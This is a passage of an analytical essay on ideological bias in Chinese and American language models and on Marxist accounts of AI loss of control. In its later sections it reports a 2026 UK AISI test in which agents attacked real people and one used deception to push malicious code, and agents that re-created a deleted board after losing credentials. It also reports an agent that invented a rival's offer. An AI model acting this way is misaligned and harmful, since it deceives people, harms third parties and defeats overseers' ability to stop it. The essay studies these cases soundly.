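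The third stage also requires users to change their minds. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which five exchanges with a chatbot shifted American voters' stated support by 3.9 percentage points. That is a large effect for a short conversation, though it doesn't show how much of the shift remains a year later. People in China would also need access to the foreign model. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu) reports that the government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, less than three months after its release.

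### Chen and Sun's reading of ChatGPT

The most direct Chinese evidence is Chen and Sun's (2026) discourse analysis, *Research on the Construction of ChatGPT's Discourse Concerning China*. They gave ChatGPT keywords connected with "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and studied the answers, partly with software that finds patterns across texts. They used the British linguist Norman Fairclough's three-level framework, which covers a text's wording, how people produce and receive it, and the society around it.

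Chen and Sun find negative narratives about authoritarianism, human rights, and threat and conflict in ChatGPT's wording. They also find that ChatGPT mixes attributed and unattributed views, which lets it avoid responsibility for them. It presents arguments for and against before summing up, which they think makes the text more persuasive while concealing its position. They attribute these results to Western-dominated data, the way AI produces text, and American and Western political and capitalist ideology, and they conclude that ChatGPT has become an agent of that ideology.

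This method can show which themes recur, but it is much weaker at explaining why, because one can't tell from the answers alone what was in the training data or what the raters preferred. The treatment of balanced answers is also a problem. If criticism of China is evidence of bias and balance is evidence of hidden bias, it is hard to see what ChatGPT could have written, other than praise, that would have counted in its favour.

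Chen and Sun's abstract gives no number of prompts or answers and no model version, and it mentions no comparison. Three comparisons would help:

- **Other countries:** If ChatGPT also brings up police violence when someone asks about American democracy, it may be critical of governments in general.
- **Other models:** The same keywords put to DeepSeek would show how much depends on the developer.
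- **The facts:** An answer that mentions imprisoned dissidents is biased only if it exaggerates, or leaves out similar facts about other countries.

Researchers could test whether ChatGPT treats China differently from other countries by using the design of *Quite Good, but Not Enough* (2024). The study had GPT-3.5 describe the nationalities of 195 countries in Chinese and English, using three kinds of prompt and four randomness settings. Most of the 4,680 resulting texts were positive, but they were about nationalities, so they don't contradict a finding about China's political system.

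### Political slant in American and Chinese models

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the first stage of the mechanism in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for text that closely matched news articles scripted by the Party's Publicity Department or carried by an official study app. More than 3.1 million documents matched, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. They made up 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part of the dataset. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent.

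They then trained Llama 2, an open-weight American model, on more of the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The original model answered yes when asked "Is China an autocracy?", but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

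So Wang Qianyi is right that political values can enter through data, but in this case the Chinese state influenced an American model. Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to Beijing 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. In a larger test with an AI judge, the figure was 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. This is compatible with Chen and Sun's findings, because an answer can be more favourable than its English equivalent and still be critical. But a user in China who asks ChatGPT about the Party in Chinese will probably get a milder account than someone who asks in English.

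Huang and Lin's team compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They turned news stories into 1,200 general questions without names or places, and asked both models each question in three written forms. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o, acting as judge, labelled as slanted.

| Language of the question | Chinese propaganda: DeepSeek-R1 | Chinese propaganda: o3-mini-high | Anti-American: DeepSeek-R1 | Anti-American: o3-mini-high |
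|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.4% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| English | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% |

The language of the question affects how often answers contain propaganda more than the model's nationality does. The two models differ more clearly in how they portray the United States. The threshold for propaganda was low, since an answer needed only one mild sign on any of five scales, but a human annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 93 per cent of a small sample of DeepSeek's answers. The researchers work in Taiwan, mostly at Taiwan AI Labs, and they looked only for slant in Beijing's favour or against Washington. A model full of American propaganda would have scored zero on both measures, so the study can't test Chen and Sun's accusation.

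American government testing has the same limitation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that this Chinese model, released in November 2025, agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", and a Chinese specialist in ideological security could make the same argument about ChatGPT.

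The largest differences are in what models refuse to discuss. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, a hundred times each. When they asked in Chinese, the American models refused at most 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for ChatGLM, 32 for Baidu's Ernie Bot, about 36 for DeepSeek and 60 for BaiChuan. Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models.

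The effect of language isn't always the same. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found that the major Chinese ones scored lower on its benchmark in English than in Chinese. DeepSeek passed five of ten questions in Chinese and one in English. The paper infers that developers deliberately promote Beijing's position to foreigners, but for two of its three Chinese examples, Qwen and Kimi, the scores in the two languages differ by only one question.

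Tests of this kind leave out values that have little to do with China. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys of moral attitudes to ten American and ten Chinese models and compared the models' answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, the Chinese models leaned towards American answers only slightly less than the American models did. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, made little difference. The other survey is weaker evidence, because the average Chinese respondent's answers to it were also slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese respondents.

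A Chinese model can therefore repeat the Party's position on Taiwan and still express American attitudes to divorce. If ideological security means protecting a whole set of values, this supports the Chinese authors' worry better than anything in Chen and Sun's abstract. This evidence concerns domestic models.

### Domestic models, selected text and official rules

Haslett's results suggest that building models in China, the obvious remedy, solves only part of the problem. Liu wants intervention at every stage. He says developers should estimate the ideological risk of data before using them, and hold back or remove whatever looks dangerous or unpredictable. They should also build values such as justice, integrity and harmony into the design, and use some algorithms to check others. He calls for the Party to lead because he considers it the only force strong enough to master capital.

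The Llama 2 experiment suggests that selecting training text works, since a fairly small number of articles changed the model's answers. But a model trained without any text about a protest can't explain it, even to an official who needs to know. Pan and Xu point out that censorship has already removed much of this material from the Chinese internet.

The main legal instrument is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", twelve official values that include prosperity, democracy, freedom, the rule of law, patriotism and integrity. An American company could endorse most of these, so the article's prohibitions are more restrictive. They cover content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image.

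Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Under Article 20, the administration can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules, and Article 21 provides for penalties under existing laws. The administration also runs campaigns. It says that during one, between April and July 2025, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their filters for political and pornographic content.

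Technical standards set numerical thresholds for these general requirements. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It requires developers to reject any source of training text in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful, and violations of core socialist values come first on its list of risks. Developers must also keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. They must keep at least 500 more that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroes, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. A developer therefore cannot safely have its model refuse all questions about the political system. A recommended national standard on the same subject, GB/T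 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, but these labels do not show whose values the content reflects.

Pan and Xu's results are consistent with these rules working. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study released before the *Interim Measures* took effect, refused far less often than the others, and the gap between Chinese and American models shrank on less sensitive questions. They warn that the study can't establish a cause, and a single early model is weak evidence about timing.

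### The same mechanism at home

Liu's argument about capital applies equally to regulators. If a regulator helps set the purpose of training, the model's answers will favour that regulator. Waight and colleagues demonstrated this with the Party's articles, and their comparison of 37 countries suggests that it isn't unique to China. In countries with less media freedom, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the national language than in English.

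Some Party writers want to use this influence abroad. According to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing must harness AI to boost China's image on the 'global stage'*, an article in the Central Party School's newspaper urged propaganda officials to use technology such as ChatGPT to "guide international discourse". Li and colleagues at the defence university include "tit for tat" among their principles for countering infiltration. Both positions assume that Chinese models can carry values, just as American ones can.

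A defender can accept all this and reply that no model is neutral and that each society may choose its own values. The first claim is right, because developers have to decide which text to include and which answers to reward. Even a model that gives both sides of every question needs someone to decide which questions have two sides. The second claim also has some merit, since few people would want a foreign company to decide what their children learn about their country's history. Americans who worry about DeepSeek can hardly object to the principle.

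But if every model has values, Chen and Sun don't discredit ChatGPT by finding values in it. They would also have to show that those values are bad, that they are hidden, or that Chinese users have no alternative. The last is untrue, since Chinese users have hundreds of registered domestic services.

The charge that models hide their values is fair, but it applies to Chinese models as well as foreign ones. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model's answer to a question about internet censorship was that the government manages the internet according to law. The answer omitted the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites, and gave no sign that anything was missing. Qiu's proposal that companies disclose the value assumptions behind a chatbot's modest manner is a good one. China's rules are at least public, but a reader who knows that a model must uphold core socialist values still can't tell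 which facts are missing from a particular answer.

The reply also assumes that "society" does the choosing. In practice, companies choose, under the Party's supervision in China and mostly by themselves in the United States. Liu would answer that the Party acts for the people, which leads back to the dispute about whom the Party represents. And a society's right to choose values doesn't extend to facts, so the claim that Liu Xiaobo was Japanese is false whatever people think of his views.

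Both governments may also overestimate how durable a model's values are. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports a test by CTGT, a San Francisco company that trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The censorship didn't carry over. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that the state had held Uyghurs in such facilities. The test used 152 pairs of questions but only one pair of models, so the result, though encouraging, doesn't show that the same would happen with other models.

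### Controlling values and controlling a machine

Ideological security is about whose values a model expresses when it works as its makers intend. Loss of control is about a model that acts against its operators' intentions when nobody can reliably correct or stop it. Better control reduces the second concern but increases the first. If OpenAI could make ChatGPT do exactly what the company wanted, an engineer worried about loss of control would be relieved, while a Chinese official worried about American influence would have more to fear.

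The theory of ideological risk doesn't depend on AI being powerful either. Wang Qianyi writes that ChatGPT has already brought the change from weak to strong AI, and Liu writes that AI is still weak, yet they describe much the same danger. A printed encyclopaedia with a foreign editor could pose the same danger. Liu does warn readers to guard against a technological singularity, at which machines would select and improve their own operating systems. But the consequence he names is that machines would begin to educate people by themselves, so even here he is concerned with influence over people's minds.

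A test of values can miss behaviour like that of the Wuhan factory's flour-buying agent. The agent invented a rival's offer, violating integrity, one of the twelve core values, but it might still have given an excellent answer to a test question about honesty in business. The official questions test a model's written replies to prompts, but the factory's owner needed to know what the agent would do on the fourth day of a job, with a target to meet and nobody watching.

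The two kinds of control overlap in training. A developer who can't reliably give a model core socialist values probably can't reliably make it obey an order to stop, and Betley's team showed in their insecure-code experiment that training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Liu proposes a system of algorithms that check one another, with a mechanism for monitoring and halting a deployed algorithm. He intends the mechanism to keep bias and discrimination out of the output, but an agent in the middle of a six-day job would also need one, and it would have to respond to the agent's actions as well as its words.

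## Whether a theory of ownership leaves room for loss of control

A mechanism for halting an agent is worth building only if agents might need halting. A familiar Marxist argument implies that this is the wrong thing to worry about:

- AI is a product of human labour and has no ends of its own.
- The harm it does therefore comes from the social relations behind it, above all from who owns it and what the owners want.
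- Anyone who fears AI itself therefore mistakes a relation between people for a power of things.

The last step recalls what Marx calls the fetishism of commodities. People in a market treat changes in price as if the goods themselves caused them, when they result from what producers and buyers do. In the same way, people say a machine is taking jobs when a company is dismissing workers.

The argument shifts attention from the machine to its owner. But someone could accept everything Marx wrote about ownership and still think AI might escape its operators' control, unless one of the argument's three steps rules out such an escape.

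### From "not human" to "cannot rule"

Yuan Wei, of the School of Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, gives the full argument in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (2021). He claims that people who fear AI's rule tacitly assume that AI is a person with abilities beyond everyone else's, then uses a version of the argument from practice to show that it isn't a person.

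In Yuan's account, practice is purposeful and creative, and people know what they are doing. AI only carries out instructions, either directly or through a learning algorithm that people designed, and can't go beyond the range its rules allow. AlphaGo, for example, beat Lee Sedol without knowing that it was playing Go. Yuan supports this with the American philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following an English rulebook, and the people outside take him for a native speaker.

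Yuan adds that AI has no needs, not even animal ones such as hunger, and never comes to understand the things it works on. Yuan calls AI "machine 2.0" and concludes that it can neither surpass humans in every respect nor rule them.

The claim about creativity is harder to defend now that AI systems have proved conjectures that were open for decades. The rest may well be true, but the conclusion also requires the premise that only a being capable of practice could get beyond people's control. The computer worm that the American student Robert Morris released in 1988 is a counterexample. He meant it to spread quietly from one computer to the next, but a design mistake made it copy itself far too often, and it disabled thousands of machines. Morris couldn't stop it, even though it was a human product with no purposes, needs or understanding.

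Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that a considerable share of them define out-of-control AI by mental states such as consciousness or sentience. Yuan's argument that AI has no mind is relevant to those papers, but it does not answer people who define loss of control by what a system does.

### Whose harm counts

In the second half of the article, Yuan sorts AI's risks by economic system. Under capitalism he expects unemployment, wider inequality, trade in private data and war. He also traces Stephen Hawking's fear of human extinction to rival capitalist countries arming themselves with intelligent weapons. Under socialism he expects only small and controllable risks, such as people using AI to attack one another in personal disputes, and he writes that China's system has fundamentally resolved the major ones.

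Nearly every item on these lists involves people using AI against other people or at their expense. The lists have no place for an accident that serves nobody's interests. Yuan does mention one of the pessimists' worries, that AI has a degree of autonomy, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for its actions. He grants that the pessimists have a point, but he leaves this worry out when he compares capitalism with socialism.

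Wang Yaqi (2026), of the school of Marxism at Shandong Second Medical University, starts from the same premises but reaches a different conclusion. In *基于马克思的“机器体系”叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系* (roughly, "Building a new human-machine relationship on Marx's account of machinery"), she argues that capital gives the machine its soul and dominates workers through it. She blames the social system and proposes a reasonable framework of institutions as the remedy.

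But she also writes that nobody can derive AI's characteristics directly from Marx's account of machinery, because AI shows some agency and autonomy. She says people who worry about AI's evolution are thinking less about jobs than about a system that escapes human control and turns on them. She traces this fear to the opaque way AI acquires knowledge. She therefore considers it urgent to turn "value alignment" from an ethical principle into engineering standards that developers can verify and apply.

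That recommendation makes sense only if some of the danger comes from something other than capital. Otherwise a better owner would remove it, and engineers would have nothing left to verify. Wang Yaqi doesn't comment on this tension, and she credits Chinese socialism with a structural advantage in managing AI. But her article shows that a Marxist can blame capital for what machines have done to workers and still regard getting machines to obey as an unsolved engineering problem.

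### Controlling an industry and controlling a system

Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, denies outright that humanity is losing control. His *The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Marxist critique of the "alignment problem". Pan Jinqian, a doctoral student at Qufu Normal University's school of Marxism, translated it into Chinese for Jishou University's social science journal.

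In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Cugurullo finds three mistakes in it. The first is to treat AI as something that acts of its own will. He calls this animism, and thinks people fall back on it because it is easier to credit a chatbot with a personality than to study its algorithms. The second is to believe that AI development has become unmanageable. The third, which follows from the other two, is to expect computer scientists and philosophers to restore control by writing better algorithms and principles.

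Cugurullo disputes the second, following the American political theorist Langdon Winner, who insisted that somebody always makes the decisions behind industrialisation. Governments write national AI strategies and restrict exports of chips. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman sets the pace of Neom, a planned region of automated cities in Saudi Arabia. City governments and technology companies jointly run China's smart-city projects. Cugurullo concludes that a few powerful people use undemocratic decisions to control how AI develops and spreads, and that nobody else ever had control to lose.

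This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that technology advances by itself. But all the evidence is about control over an industry, meaning who decides what to build and how fast. The crown prince could choose every robot in Neom and still not know what one of them will do in a situation its designers didn't foresee. Cugurullo reports that the scientists who build large models do not fully understand them. He uses this to explain why people imagine minds in machines, but it is also a reason to doubt that the builders can control everything the models do.

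Even control over the industry is weaker than he suggests. He cites the view that Chinese technology companies must keep innovating to survive in a ruthless market. If so, each company can direct its own research but none can safely slow down, and a Marxist should recognise that as a limit on the capitalist's freedom.

Cugurullo's political proposals would do more to address loss of control than his diagnosis suggests. He wants citizens to be able to refuse some kinds of AI altogether, which would remove the need for a way to halt them later. His example is San Francisco, where protests in 2022 stopped the deployment of weaponised police robots.

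### Wang Xingfu on obedience

Wang Xingfu, the Fudan philosopher who later discussed DeepSeek's release, argued for taking loss of control seriously in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. The essay *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* (roughly, "The arrival of post-Anthropocene civilisation and ChatGPT's ultimate question") first covers more familiar problems, including lost work, new inequality, dependence and loneliness. Wang is more alarmed by the problems of transparency (what GPT actually is) and controllability (what people can do about it).

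Wang accepts that, on the usual understanding, GPT is a thing and not a subject, and that in 2023 it still relied on human prompts. But if GPT displays human powers of thought and, after rapid improvement, can also do things no human can, Wang argues that it becomes pointless to keep asking whether it is conscious or a subject. For Wang, the important question is then whether people have created a thing that can completely escape their control.

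Wang connects this with the three laws of robotics that the novelist Isaac Asimov proposed in 1942. A robot must not harm people, must obey them unless obeying would cause harm, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws. According to Wang, whether GPT harms people depends on the second law, obedience. No expert, at OpenAI or elsewhere, has explained how GPT's abilities emerged, so nobody can guarantee that it will always follow orders.

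Someone could accept both this argument and everything Yuan says about practice, because obedience is a matter of behaviour. The argument does move quickly from a lack of explanation to a lack of any guarantee. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and they had good reason to trust it because they had seen its effects in millions of patients. But developers usually have only months of tests behind a new model, and they often replace it before they have long experience with it.

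Wang first takes advice on what to do from Walter Benjamin, the German critic who pictured progress as a storm blowing the angel of history backwards into the future while he longs to stop and mend what is broken. Progress needs continuity, but disaster comes without warning, so someone has to cut the burning fuse before the spark reaches the dynamite. Wang applies this to the companies racing to build large models, and admits that nobody knows how close disaster is. Heidegger and Marcuse add a reason to act early, because if domination enters a technology when people design it, they have to look for the danger at that stage.

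The philosopher Andrew Feenberg offers a less drastic response, treating technology as a field of struggle whose outcome is still open. The people a technology affects can argue over it, help design it and adapt it to their needs. He argues that the main defect of modern technology is that these people have little or no control over its design and operation.

Wang treats Benjamin and Feenberg as two extremes, Benjamin for a final decision and Feenberg for everyday politics, and leaves the choice between them to a judgement of the facts. The two positions depend on each other more than this suggests. Somebody needs the authority to cut Benjamin's fuse, and Feenberg's politics is a way of deciding who should have it. But public debate takes months, and an AI agent can do its damage in an afternoon. Whoever wins the authority will also need a system that can be stopped, which engineers have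 to build.

### Capital as a power that moves itself

Marx offers Wang Xingfu's side more support than the deflecting argument implies. In *Capital* he contrasts two ways of using money. A baker who sells bread to buy shoes is finished once she has the shoes. Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. A capitalist's money follows M–C–M′, where M′ is larger than M. Someone who turns 100 yuan into 110 has no more reason to stop at 110 than at 100, so the movement has no natural end. Marx calls this expanding value an "automatic subject".

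This happens even if the capitalists aren't greedy. If one bakery owner stops investing, rivals with better ovens will undersell her until she closes. Marx calls competition a coercive law that acts on each capitalist from outside. So people have made a mindless system that pursues something like a goal, and none of the people who serve it can stop it alone. The *Communist Manifesto* compares bourgeois society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the powers he has called up, and this comparison is probably the source of Liu Haijun's demon.

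Marx describes machinery as confronting its makers in a similar way. Wang Yaqi quotes his remarks that science appears to labour as an alien, hostile and ruling power, and that an "iron man" opposes the man of flesh and blood. Marx blames capital for this and doesn't attribute intentions to machines, but he thinks the power is real. A baker ruined by falling prices can't save herself by realising that a price is a relation between people. Marx writes that producers are controlled by the movement of things instead of controlling it. The third step of the deflecting argument therefore fails by Marx's own standard, since finding a social relation behind a power doesn't show that the power is imaginary or that anyone commands it.

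Bareis and colleagues found one paper, by Leggett, that directly compares capital with AI. Leggett argues that people have already created a corporate market machine that can manipulate individuals better than any human could. But we can't use the comparison to predict what AI will do, because capital acts only through people, who can strike or pass a law, while an AI agent can take steps that no person has taken or even knows about.

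### The UK test of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a British government department, tested how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge that involved finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to place malicious code in a real software project and used deception to try to get it approved. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

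AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the conditions differed from those in which the public uses such models. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going out of bounds. But in other runs an agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, though AISI hadn't forbidden it either because it hadn't thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

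Whether this was loss of control depends on whether AISI could reliably stop the agents. AISI ended every run within an hour of the security alert, but the alert came on 28 July and the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Nobody corrected it for up to three days, because nobody was watching for it. Scientific American describes something closer to loss of control at one company, where agents had been collaborating through a shared board. The company deleted the board and revoked the agents' credentials, but they re-created the board by another method and carried on.

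The deflecting argument doesn't explain the British case well. According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its task. Neither Anthropic nor the British government stood to gain from an attack on a volunteer's code, so this wasn't a capitalist application in any ordinary sense, and it wasn't a conflict between people who used AI as a weapon. People gave the agent its aim, as Yuan would expect, but they didn't choose its victim or tell it to deceive.

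Wang Xingfu's question about obedience fits better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A philosopher could debate what Mythos 5 understood, and AISI says its own evidence on this is mixed. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning suggests that it believes the situation is a simulation.

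### What ownership explains

A Marxist could explain parts of the incident. The maintainer had no say in a test that reached into his or her project, and neither did anyone else who received the agent's messages. This is Feenberg's complaint about people who have no control over a technology that affects them. AISI writes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Competition between companies helps to explain the pace of that advance, which left AISI less time to reconsider.

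Commercial pressure may also have helped make the agent persistent. Customers pay for agents that finish the job, so companies have a reason to reward persistence in training, and AISI lists persistence first among the causes. But a public owner would want persistent agents too. A health ministry would have little use for one that gave up whenever a hospital's records were in the wrong format. State planners can also set targets that reward the wrong behaviour. State-owned Soviet factories with output targets in tonnes had a reason to make their products needlessly heavy.

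The differences between models are harder to explain by ownership. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent), and none of the remaining 44, which used five other models. The numbers are small, the faulty instructions affected only some runs, and weaker models may have been unable to take such actions. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI are both private American companies competing for the same customers. If their models really differ this much, the cause must be something more specific than private ownership, such as how each company trained its model.

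Who ran the test also made little difference. Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness when it investigated incidents in its own evaluations, including one in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the tests at three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and at AISI, a government body, was a lack of monitoring.

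Marxists can respond by dropping the idea that ownership explains everything about a machine. *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, notes that the Frankfurt School, especially Marcuse, disputed that the politics of technology is simply a matter of property rights. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli observes that theories of value explain automation as part of an economic process but usually do not explain its design.

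Marcuse's own theory has to be extended somewhat to cover loss of control. He thought that interests in domination enter the construction of a technology. The idea fits a machine tool that weakens skilled workers, because somebody benefits from the design, but nobody wanted a model that deceives a software maintainer. A Marxist account of Mythos 5 would have to allow that training can give a machine a disposition that serves nobody's interests, including its owner's. This is consistent with Marx, and AISI (2026) already separates the two things such an account would have to cover. These are containment, which should prevent harm however a model behaves, and alignment, which is whether the model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

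### Whether public ownership would reduce the risk

Public ownership could still help by easing competition. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100 million yuan, and each can either release a new model now or spend six more months testing it. If they release at the same time, each earns 50 million. If one goes first, it earns 80 million and the other earns 20 million. A rushed release carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident that does 1,000 million yuan of damage, of which the company pays 100 million. Rushing therefore costs the company 10 million on average. The table shows each company's expected earnings in millions of yuan.

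| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 50 | 20 |
| Company rushes | 70 | 40 |

Each company earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and earn 40 million each, although each would earn 50 million if both waited. Each rushed release also costs other people 90 million on average. This is a small example of Marx's coercive law of competition. A single public owner that served the whole market and counted all the damage would wait.

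A government could get the same result without owning anything. If each company had to pay for all the damage, rushing would cost it 100 million on average, and neither would rush. An enforceable agreement to wait would also work. Waiting is easier when whoever decides has to answer for the whole cost and needn't fear a rival, and public ownership is one way to arrange this.

Public ownership would work only within one country. Cugurullo's examples of national AI strategies and chip restrictions show governments competing as companies do, and Wang Xingfu later observed that governments had pushed safety aside in the global AI race after DeepSeek's release. Two state-owned laboratories in rival countries could face the same incentives as private companies, with military advantage in place of revenue.

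Public owners can also hide faults. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl reactor, which had no competitors. Tests at another plant in 1983 had revealed a dangerous flaw in the control rods used in this type of reactor, but by the time the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, nobody had corrected the flaw or properly warned the operators. AISI could publish an embarrassing report about Mythos 5 partly because it doesn't own the model, though it also published its own mistakes. A state that both built and tested its models would need to keep the testers independent of the builders.

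The example also assumes that six months of testing prevents the accident. If developers don't know how to train a model that stays within its limits, the public owner can wait and still release a model with the same fault. Waiting would help by giving engineers time to look for a solution, and a public owner could pay them to look even if no customer had asked for one, but they might not find one.

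## How much attention Marxist writing on AI gives to loss of control

Engineers will get time and money to look for such a solution only if enough people think they need one. Wang Xingfu and Wang Yaqi show that a Marxist can think so, but finding out how much Marxists write about loss of control requires counting. Two researchers in Finland have counted the topics in Chinese articles on AI ethics. Neither singled out Marxist authors, so their results describe the wider Chinese discussion of AI ethics.

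### The discussion before ChatGPT

Zhu Junhua (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, searched CNKI, China's main academic database, for articles on "AI ethics" published in leading social-science journals between 2011 and 2020. The search returned 328 articles, and Zhu read the 262 relevant ones line by line and tagged the issues they raised. The review mostly reflects a single year, since 289 of the 328 articles dated from 2020 and only three from before 2019.

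| Issue | Tags | Typical concern |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | Surveillance and misuse of personal data |
| Equality | 95 | Price discrimination, unequal access, monopolies |
| Agency | 88 | AI as a moral agent, the singularity |
| Responsibility | 58 | Harm for which nobody takes the blame |
| Security | 50 | Malfunctions, arms races, hostile propaganda |
| Freedom | 49 | Information cocoons |
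| Autonomy | 42 | People who rely too heavily on AI |
| Unemployment | 41 | Lost jobs |
| Legality | 39 | AI's status in criminal and copyright law |
| Transparency | 37 | Algorithms that nobody can inspect |

Zhu's table has no row for loss of control. Much of it would fall under agency, which includes both fears of a singularity and the question of whether someone could marry an AI. Some would fall under security, which includes malfunctions. The "autonomy" row covers people's loss of independence. Agency was tagged 88 times, so at most 88 articles, no more than a third of the sample, discussed it. It is unknown how many of those discussed machines escaping control.

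Even so, agency came third, with more than twice as many tags as unemployment. Chinese scholars were interested in what AI might become, though they approached it through Go and science fiction more than through engineering. They cited AlphaGo 28 times, more than any other case. They cited Asimov's laws of robotics 37 times and the Chinese government's own principles for responsible AI 21 times. Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences.

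Zhu also found that these scholars said little about sustainability or solidarity, and very little about AI systems the Chinese government had introduced, such as facial recognition for surveillance. Most of their examples of misconduct were foreign. Google appears 41 times and Baidu five. Zhu suggests that authors may be avoiding controversy at home, or that journals may be filtering out criticism of domestic cases.

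### China and the EU, 2015 to 2024

*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), a University of Helsinki master's thesis, covers a longer period and a much larger sample. It compares 1,442 articles, 844 by authors at Chinese institutions and 598 by authors at EU institutions. Jiang used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each article yes or no for each of 29 topics. One topic was "uncontrollability", which Jiang defines as AI behaviour that people can't predict, understand or control.

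Authors in China and the EU both wrote a great deal about privacy, autonomy and agency. Chinese authors raised uncontrollability and security more often, while EU authors wrote more about transparency, fairness and inclusivity. Comparing 2015–19 with 2020–24, Jiang found that interest in uncontrollability and unemployment declined in the EU, while attention to privacy, fairness and transparency grew in China. Chinese authors favoured legislation and, increasingly, technical solutions. Although they raised uncontrollability more often, they were less likely than European authors to propose human oversight.

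These results are weaker than the size of the sample suggests. GPT-4o-mini was given only the name of each topic, not a definition, and a passing mention could count as a yes. An article like Yuan Wei's, which denies that AI can rule people, could be counted the same way as one that warns of it. The two sets of articles also differ in discipline, with 84 per cent of the Chinese ones coming from the social sciences, compared with 45 per cent of the European ones. The EU trend starts from only 23 articles published before 2020.

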